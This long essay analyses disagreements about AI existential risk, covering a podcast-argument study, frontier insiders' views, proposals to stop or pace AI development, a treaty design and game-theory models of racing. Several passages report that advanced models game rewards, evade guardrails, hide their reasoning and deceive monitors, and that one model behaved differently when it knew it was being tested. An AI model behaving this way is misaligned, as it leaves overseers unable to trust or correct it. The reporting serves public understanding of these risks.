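People who explain their own reasoning don't always know which step their opponents reject. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find that step by comparing the arguments of people, many of whom had never debated each other. They used long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They first released the study in December 2025 and extended it in September 2026.

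Language models summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then broke every opinion down into a conclusion and its premises. A premise could be a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and settled the final version. Where an argument had a gap, the models supplied the premise that the guest seemed to be assuming. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one added premise.

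The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compared that task to writing the most complex program ever without a single bug, then keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are overstated, because AI will improve gradually and good systems will counter bad ones. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI's abilities and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

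The study paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two conclusions were incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. The study then used models to identify root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on any other disagreement in the pair. About 40% of these concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% facts and 11% values. If disagreements had followed the mix of premises in the arguments, 39% would have concerned facts and 11% forecasts. The two sides mostly accept the same description of today's AI but disagree about what will follow from it. Pessimists often argued that AI was outpacing human oversight. Optimists often argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that people design AI and need not give it dangerous drives.

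If that is right, evidence could narrow the dispute, because researchers can check forecasts against events and test claims about causes. The method can detect values even when people leave them unstated. The models inferred over 40% of the value premises, and values accounted for about a third of the disagreements about AI companions. Koçak and colleagues also cite a similar result from a separate project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months.

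A better reason for caution is that one podcast host chose all the speakers. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the harder step of deciding where two arguments conflict. More importantly for politics, the study's conclusions on existential risk are about p0, the danger itself, so two guests who agreed on the danger but disagreed about a treaty would not count as opponents. The study therefore cannot explain why Amodei and Lifland disagree, although their differences are also about forecasts and causes.

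### Why people who see the danger keep building

Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI scene in San Francisco, asked researchers from frontier companies how they thought AI would affect the world. She described these conversations in an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded on 4 June 2026, according to its post *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026). Some of the researchers were friends and others strangers, and she spoke to each for about an hour. She did not say how many she had met. All spoke off the record, which encourages candour but means that nobody else can check what they said.

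Sun asked her interviewees what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all said they had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left. It was also not uncommon for them to think AI had about a 10% chance of killing everybody. When she asked why they were building it, many said that AI could end disease and make goods so cheap that nobody would need to work. Many also thought that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did. On that view, leaving would achieve nothing, and staying might make the result safer. Some wanted a financial stake in the future before their labour lost its value.

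These are reasons for keeping a job, and not all of them are reasons to oppose regulation. The hope of great benefits is a reason to oppose a law that would slow every company, but the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway is not, because the law would bind other developers too. A researcher who stays at Anthropic only for fear of what its rivals would do without it ought to find such a law attractive. The argument counts against a law only if governments can't stop the rivals either, and Sun did find a broad belief that the path of technology is already set. But in their July 2026 letter, employees asked for the US government's help, so at least some people who keep building think governments could make a difference.

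Sun also met a few influential people who did not much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. She considers this a niche view, and people probably express it even less often in public. Someone who holds it can accept every forecast about humanity losing control and still deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues found relatively few such disagreements about values in the existential risk debate, but a public podcast is a bad place to look for them. Fear of ridicule may also keep some people quiet about the opposite view. Sun says that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, though it carries less stigma inside the frontier companies than among start-ups and their investors.

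The Hugging Face attack came a month after that interview. On 24 November Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Mint reported that researchers and executives disagreed over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders wanted to halt training while others thought the problems were fixable. Insiders were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

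The sources worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and get around guardrails, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. They said the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Evan Hubinger had told McLean that deception was the main danger to test for. Deception was largely a prediction in 2023, but by late 2026 insiders said they had seen it.

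Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) describes leaders as focused on growth, investment and the race with China. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow or hold back releases even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

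Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Their dispute was also about what the companies should do. Someone who wants Anthropic to halt training might favor a law, a deal with OpenAI or a unilateral stop, and might distrust the government as much as they distrust management.

### Stated reasons and causes

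The reasons people give for a view when asked may differ from its causes, meaning the things that would have changed the view had they been different. People may not know the causes, or may have an interest in hiding them. Sun suspects that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care, because the best researchers care about it. Richard Ngo, one of McLean's respondents, made a similar point about the safety movement. Its members seek money and influence for what they say are good reasons, and an outsider can't easily distinguish this from a simple desire for power.

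The settings also bias the answers in different ways. A signatory who will see the final text has reason to sound thoughtful, while an anonymous source may have a grievance against their employer. A reason that comes up in several settings is less likely to be a product of any one of them. The worry that people do not understand the systems they are building came up among both the 2023 signatories and Axios's sources, as did the complaint that competition drives companies to go too fast. This overlap makes it more likely that people sincerely hold these reasons, but something else could still have led them to take their stance.

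The third column of the table shows what people were explaining when they gave each reason, because many of them were not talking about laws.

| Reason | Direction | What people were explaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition stops companies from slowing down by themselves | For action | Signing the pause letter | Struckman and Kupiec |
| A public demand gets regulators' attention even if it fails | For action | Signing the pause letter | Struckman and Kupiec |
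| Compulsory tests could catch a dangerous model before release | For action | Support for regulation | McLean |
| Researchers need time to try more approaches to safety | For action | Support for slowing down | McLean |
| AI is outpacing human oversight | For action | Pessimism about existential risk | Koçak and colleagues |
| Models game their rewards and conceal their reasoning | For action | Alarm about unreleased models | Daily Sabah, on Axios's report |
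| Rules slow careful countries and leave reckless ones ahead | Against action | Doubts about regulation | McLean |
| A pause drives research underground and leaves safety researchers with weak models | Against a pause | Opposition to a pause | McLean |
| No credible path leads to superintelligence soon | Against action | Optimism about existential risk | Koçak and colleagues |
| The benefits are worth the risk | Against action | Working at a frontier company | 80,000 Hours |
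| Someone will build it anyway | Against action, if governments cannot stop them | Working at a frontier company | 80,000 Hours |
| The problems are fixable | Against a halt | Willingness to continue development | Daily Sabah, on Axios's report |
| Humans need not stay in charge | Against action | Indifference to losing control | 80,000 Hours |

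## The case for stopping now, alone if necessary

People who want to stop now reject the excuse, which many researchers gave Sun, that somebody would build superintelligence whether or not they took part. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He thinks anyone who carries on needs a very good reason, and he flatly rejects the argument that someone else would do it anyway.

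Deontologists believe that certain acts are wrong even if they turn out for the best. Racing to superintelligence looks like such an act, since the builders impose a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. Zvi isn't a deontologist, and he admits that weighing harms against benefits can sometimes justify doing something wrong, but he objects to people who do it and pretend that it isn't wrong.

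Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue from ordinary safety policy instead in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments impose strict safeguards in the nuclear industry, and elsewhere, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. By that standard, half the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey already put the risk high enough to justify a halt. The comparison is imperfect because a regulator who shuts a reactor mostly ends the danger from that reactor, whereas if one AI company stops, the others can still build the system it feared.

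People who want to stop also think that nobody is close to controlling such a system. Automated training produces an AI model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can work out from those numbers how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed at much easier tasks, such as preventing models from cheating or from answering forbidden requests. A year later, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone would read it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

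The companies hope to fix the faults of current models and then have those models work out how to align their successors. In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi writes, "The plan is no plan." He thinks alignment is among the hardest jobs to hand to an AI, even a well-meaning one, because each generation would pass on its mistakes and magnify them. He also reports that the companies fear things are moving too fast for them to finish fixing even the current models.

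The rest of the case for stopping is that the public and governments may listen if insiders say plainly what they fear and give something up to say it. Many people are ready to listen, since two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez.

People reach this position from very different estimates of the risk. Herd, an outsider to MIRI, writes in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that its members seem to think doom is about 99% likely and expect an attempt to shut everything down to fail, but still consider it the least hopeless strategy. Scher and colleagues' argument works even if the risk is only 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has much more to lose if a halt goes wrong than someone who puts it at 99%.

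### Company, employee and country

The position got its current name from an opponent. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has long worried about AI and supports a global pause. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, coined the label for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and attributed three claims to its supporters:

- A company that takes the alignment problem seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
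- Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, and even if their employer is better than its competitors.
- A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others, such as China, to keep racing.

These claims need separate arguments, partly because the three kinds of stop would delay AI development by very different amounts of time. A national law binds every company in the country, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A company that stops alone can delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next company, and by roughly nothing if it is already behind. An employee who quits delays the work until the employer finds a replacement or shares out the tasks.

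A person could therefore favour an American ban whatever China did, and still see little point in Anthropic shutting down. Someone else might believe that individuals have a duty not to take part, but distrust any government with the power to impose a ban. The moral version of each claim doesn't depend on how much delay stopping would achieve. A company that considers building superintelligence wrong in the way murder is wrong has a reason to stop even if its rivals continue.

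### The treaty to prevent superintelligence

MIRI's own proposal, published in November 2025, is for every country to stop. Scher and colleagues say that if only the cautious stop, others will continue towards superintelligence. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The halt would last until researchers had dealt with the risks, which could take decades, and people could keep using existing AI.

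The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations):

| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

In late 2025, the upper limit would have stopped developers from training new models with as much computation as some models already in public use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. They also expect better methods to make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable each year. To slow these gains, the agreement would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. It would also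 ban research that would make the rules harder to check.

The checks rely on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Members would find existing chips through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, power-consumption data and surprise inspections, and would track new ones as they left the factory. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in these facilities, to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this monitoring. The United States and China would each carry out their own checks, since neither trusts the other.

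A cluster of 16 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would pass the lower threshold in about a week but need about two years to reach the prohibited level. Someone secretly breaking the rules with a cluster that small would make slow progress, unless they could link many clusters together.

The ban on research looks much harder to enforce. A large data centre needs a lot of power and equipment, but a mathematician can develop a better training method without either. The drafters would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find such people. Repeated small discoveries could eventually make 10²⁴ FLOP enough to train a dangerous model.

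Members would respond to states that refuse to join or that cheat with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt that state's attempt to build superintelligence, which presumably could mean sabotage or force. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accepts that implication. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, he says a government should obviously be willing to risk war over a foreign company's attempt to build superintelligence.

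Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, cost industry money and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They also concede that the political will doesn't yet exist, so they include a version countries could adopt in stages. They think the plan would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

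Alexander defends a similar plan in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. It would make chip factories, their customers and data centres register and accept inspections, and would eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips remotely. He compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines. Krueger goes further than either plan, and has suggested that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, and his organisation, Evitable, campaigns for enforceable international limits.

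### The campaigns

Most public campaigns also ask for a halt that binds everyone. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests for an international pause on training the most powerful models, and ControlAI lobbies lawmakers to prevent superintelligence. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence gathered tens of thousands of signatures within weeks. PauseAI and ControlAI also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader appeal to keep humans in charge of AI. About 40 other organisations endorsed it too, including an actors' union, a teachers' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Few of them started out worrying about extinction, and endorsing the declaration doesn't show that they want AI development to stop.

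Far fewer people join street protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, the organisers wanted each company to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world did. They did not target Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest but had not explicitly committed. Alexander called the demand reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that protesters planned to return to Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares went on sale to the public.

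Two hunger strikers made different demands in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic's office, demanded that the company stop unilaterally. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind's office in London, asked Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop if the other leading companies did.

The campaigns also risk being associated with violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but opponents can easily use such a link against a small movement.

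### Alexander's objection

The treaty and most of the campaigns want everyone to stop together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Alexander had complained that the debate on pausing AI kept getting stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. But by 31 October he was worried that people on his own side had embraced unilateral stops.

His argument rests on two plans, simplified from a longer list by the AI Futures Project. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. In Plan C, which assumes no such pause, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then pause together for as long as their lead lasts and spend that time on safety research. They don't pause until AI is on the brink of superintelligence, so that it can help with the research. Just before a less careful competitor overtakes them, they release a superintelligence that they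 hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous, but he can't think of much that is better if the race can't be stopped.

Suppose the most careful company leads by six months at the critical moment. Under Plan C, the company uses those six months for safety research. If its best safety staff have already resigned, it will get less done in that time. If the company shut down a year earlier, a competitor that cares little about safety is in front, and there may be no lead to use for safety research.

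Alexander says that before about 2023, people in AI safety thought a global pause so unlikely that they mainly prepared for Plan C. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he set out to explain why most of the movement was not hostile to AI companies. He agrees that the movement was right to put more effort into a global pause after ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, but he thinks "the pendulum has swung too far". He says newer members have never heard of Plan C or think it is a plot to speed up AI, and that some would ruin its chances for a tiny improvement in the chances of Plan A, or none.

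The case for stopping now depends heavily on how good the fallback is. Zvi quotes Alexander as putting his overall p(doom) at 25% and giving a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka replied that he found it extremely wild to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. The 90% applies to a company that is both well ahead and willing to use its lead to work on safety. OpenAI released Astra after testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, which suggests that it may not be willing to do this.

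Another critic, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts the people who would carry out the plan. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that Plan C does the same thing as an openly nationalist plan to win the race, because in each a group convinced of its own goodness builds something dangerous before worse people can. He cites against Alexander an old principle of Alexander's own, that people should prefer methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate, to methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force. A head start is the second kind of method, because any company can use one, whatever its intentions.

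*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is still a pause agreed by everyone, including governments. His second is a pause among the most careful companies, and he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. Buterin has a good point about self-serving stories, but it doesn't settle what a careful company should do once bargaining has failed, which is the situation Plan C is meant for.

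### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi accepts more of Alexander's argument than his tone suggests. He agrees that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so many of the scenarios in which humanity survives don't include one. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but doesn't think this means each person or group should. Some people can campaign for a treaty while others prepare for its failure.

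They disagree mainly about the effect of a few more people leaving. Zvi agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful person left the industry. But the choice is usually whether a few more people should leave and speak out, and he expects that to help Plan C as well as Plan A. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes one way this could happen. Companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the villains, because they would then struggle to keep and hire the people they need. A resignation could therefore make an employer more careful, even though it loses a careful employee.

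Zvi also has a lower opinion of the fallback. The companies might not carry it out competently, and even a company that solved alignment would need a sensible plan for the resulting AI, which he thinks nobody has. He doesn't claim to know that alignment is close to hopeless, but he finds a p(doom) above 90% easier to understand than Alexander does.

Zvi denies there is a consensus for SURA among the people Alexander is addressing, and says few hold the full version, which has no fallback. If so, much of "Against SURA" argues against a position with few defenders, though it still applies to a safety researcher deciding whether to resign now.

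### The premises that decide it

Most of the exchange fits into one small calculation. Let a be the chance of a global pause in time, A the chance that humanity survives with such a pause, and C the chance that it survives without one. The overall chance of survival is

a × A + (1 − a) × C.

Now suppose a wave of resignations raises a by x and lowers C by y. It does more good than harm if

x × (A − C) is greater than (1 − a − x) × y.

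Two hypothetical people agree that a is 10%, that A is 95%, and that the resignations would raise a to 11% but reduce humanity's chance without a pause by one-twentieth of its value. They disagree only about how large that chance is.

| | Hopeful about Plan C | Pessimistic about Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| C before the resignations | 75% | 5% |
| C after the resignations | 71.25% | 4.75% |
| Gain from a likelier pause | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
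| Loss from a weaker Plan C | 3.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Overall effect on survival | 3.1 points lower | 0.7 points higher |

The hopeful person would need the resignations to raise the chance of a pause by about 14 percentage points before supporting them. If Zvi is right that a modest number of resignations wouldn't weaken Plan C at all, y is zero and both people should welcome the resignations.

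Opinions about the difficulty of alignment matter most in this example and are the hardest to check in advance. Tests on current models can show that today's methods fail, as Astra's partly did, but they can't show whether near-superintelligent models could repair those methods in six months. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten, according to the Hindustan Times article *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*. He has stayed at Anthropic, so even a high estimate from an insider doesn't settle whether to leave.

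A global pause still looked unlikely in early December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, points out that the United States had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first call to pace the frontier. There may also be little time left to arrange a pause. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Zvi suspects that people have revised their forecasts too far. If Kokotajlo and Christiano are right, the United States and China would have to agree on a treaty and start tracking chips within about a year. Such a short deadline makes Plan A less likely, but it also gives the careful companies less time to build a lead or learn how to use it, so it does not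 clearly support Alexander's position.

How much harm a safety researcher does by leaving depends partly on who fills the job. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind would easily replace a safety researcher with someone equally talented who doesn't care about existential risk. Some people who want a halt reply that losing the researcher does little harm, because safety work on current models mainly helps companies release them sooner. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that worried staff should organise and be ready to strike.

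The best evidence that departures persuade people comes from Coxon's resignation. On 8 September he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", in posts that drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Within days Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk endorsed it, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports. If Coxon's resignation caused these responses, it had a remarkable effect for a single departure.

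Coxon's warning probably caused only some of the response. Amodei's essay cited recursive self-improvement and the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. After a conference of AI insiders and policymakers that autumn, Zvi credited both Coxon and the Hugging Face attack with waking up the companies, the public and Washington. Coxon may have succeeded because people had just seen AI agents attack a company. The next person to resign will get less attention unless something equally alarming has just happened.

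## The case for slowing down only together

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand people who still worked at frontier companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Many of them share his fear of losing control of AI, but they are less confident in what one company or country can achieve by itself. They think anyone who slows down alone will fall behind less careful rivals without making the world safer, so a slowdown has to bind all the serious competitors at once.

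Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that going slower would buy much-needed time but that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. People who want to stop now could accept this claim about what companies will do and reply that the companies ought to be more willing. The case for slowing only together needs the stronger claim that a careful company that slowed alone would make things worse, or at least no better.

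### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the short statement these employees published on 28 July, starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Companies and governments may therefore need a way to gain time. Competition discourages each of them from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

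The request is quite narrow and concerns automated AI development, in which AI does the work of building AI. The US government would support the effort without necessarily leading it, and using the tools would require a separate decision. The text contains no deadline, draft law or warning sign that would trigger a slowdown, and the word "extinction" does not appear.

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* credits this wording with much of the letter's success. The drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had demanded a pause, and left out the full scale of the danger. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, could therefore sign without knowing whether or when a slowdown will be necessary. He thinks having no plan for one would be negligent. Gao signed the same text, although he compares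 what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thinks humanity must slow down to survive. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had talked to do not want a pause.

The wording also suited senior managers. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Zvi found xAI's absence conspicuous. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so the statement was unlikely to contain a demand that OpenAI couldn't accept.

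Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He also hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees a possible need to coordinate. Matthew Rahtz, who evaluates AI models' capabilities at Google, said the recent pace of progress was a shock even after three years in that job.

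The count grew only a little after publication. GitHub user akrolsmir's (2026) plain-text copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Zvi counted 1,224 the next day, and the statement's own page showed 1,171 at one point. The organisers had evidently gathered more than nine-tenths of those names before the announcement, so the total reflects private recruitment more than public enthusiasm. The signatories are also a minority of the workforce. Even at Anthropic, which had the highest rate, only about one employee in ten had signed.

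Many people signed the 2023 pause letter without wanting a pause. Most signatories of this request probably meant it, because it was modest, but any of them could oppose an actual slowdown without contradicting themselves.

### China, and companies that ask to be stopped

Critics often call pacing naive about China. Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

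The signatories accept this argument against slowing alone. It is a stronger objection to their hope of slowing together, because China's government may refuse to join or may cheat. Some experts told Nolan that the answer was a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Amodei would also deny China advanced chips and protect American models from theft. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. Measures that make it safer for the United States to slow down may therefore make China less willing to do the same.

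Others find it suspicious that companies ask a government to stop them when they could stop themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* mocks Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did, because the company will never have to honour it if one rival always refuses. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) replied that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the debate on AI is public.

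Even a sincere leader can profit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is driving a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want the industry to police itself. His objection applies more to pacts between companies than to the July statement, which at least calls for government action.

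### The race as a game

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The points below measure how good each outcome is for the company making the choice, including its share of the harm from any disaster.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 3 |

Let r be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 10r points on average, and racing is worth 8r + 3(1 − r), or 3 + 5r. Slowing is the better choice when 10r is greater than 3 + 5r, that is, when r is above 60%.

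Game theorists call this an assurance game. Whether both companies are slowing or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone. A company that thinks its rival is 50% likely to slow expects 5 points from slowing and 5.5 from racing, so it races. Its rival may well reason the same way, in which case each gets 3 points instead of the 10 it would have got if both had slowed.

Suppose instead that a company earns 12 points by racing alone, perhaps because the winner would dominate the whole economy. Racing then averages 3 + 9r points, and slowing is better only if r exceeds 3, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing, with 12 points against 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes.

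Whether racing alone is worth 8 or 12 depends partly on how hard alignment is. An executive who expects any superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone would value racing alone far below 8, while one who trusts their own engineers might value it at 12. Two rivals can therefore disagree about which game they are in. If either has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and by these numbers the other should race too.

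Inspections that only show each company what the other is doing can raise r. That may be enough in the assurance game, but it doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty for racing changes the payoffs. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a company that races, and the penalty is 5 points, the average payoff from racing falls by 2.5 points.

Inspections can also help without any official penalty if they expose cheating early. The honest company can then start racing again before it falls far behind, which leaves the cheat with only a short lead. Suppose this raises the value of slowing alone from 0 to 2 and cuts the value of racing alone to 5. The table shows how likely a rival must be to slow for slowing to be the better choice.

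| Change to the game | If racing alone paid 8 | If racing alone paid 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 60% | Never |
| Average penalty of 2.5 points for racing | Above 10% | Above 50% |
| Average penalty of more than 3 points | Always | Always |
| Early discovery of cheating | Above 17% | Above 17% |

Discovering cheating early works only if the honest company can still catch up. If recursive self-improvement made a one-month lead permanent, inspectors who needed two months to notice the cheating would be no help.

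### Two models of a race between states

Two papers from May 2026 use more elaborate versions of this reasoning to reach opposite conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even an enormous shared danger will not stop a race that has begun.

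In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has none. Winning safely is worth 1 point. Losing to a rival whose AI stays under control is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much winning matters. Loss of control costs both states C points. Another quantity, σ, represents uncertainty about the technology, and a high σ makes speed less decisive. If L is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it should keep to a joint pause when

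C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) ÷ 0.15 − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. Below it, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which the paper calls "Trust". Above 8.9, each state should pause even if its rival races. A government that took extinction seriously would surely consider it more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, so by these numbers it should at least want a joint pause.

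A "pause" in this model is milder than the word suggests. One of the states still wins when both pause, and a state that pauses while an equal rival races keeps an 18% chance of winning safely. The model therefore describes very careful development better than it describes a ban. Roussel and colleagues cite official actions from 2023 and 2024 to show that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but these are weak evidence of the Trump administration's views. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

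Tan models when to deploy an AI system in a race where each side expects the other to keep going. The main result is that the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision. As an invented example, suppose the winner's prize is worth 10 points, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that takes 100 points from each side, and the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. Waiting is worth −20, because the waiting state runs the same risk with no chance of the prize. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the values would be −192 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 8 points.

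Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. One way to close it is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage to both sides, so that the loss no longer falls equally on everyone. The other is to make the winner share the prize, so that coming second matters less. Nobody can collect damages after extinction, but Tan replies that liability could still deter reckless deployment, because a developer can't tell beforehand whether a failure will be small enough to leave survivors who could sue.

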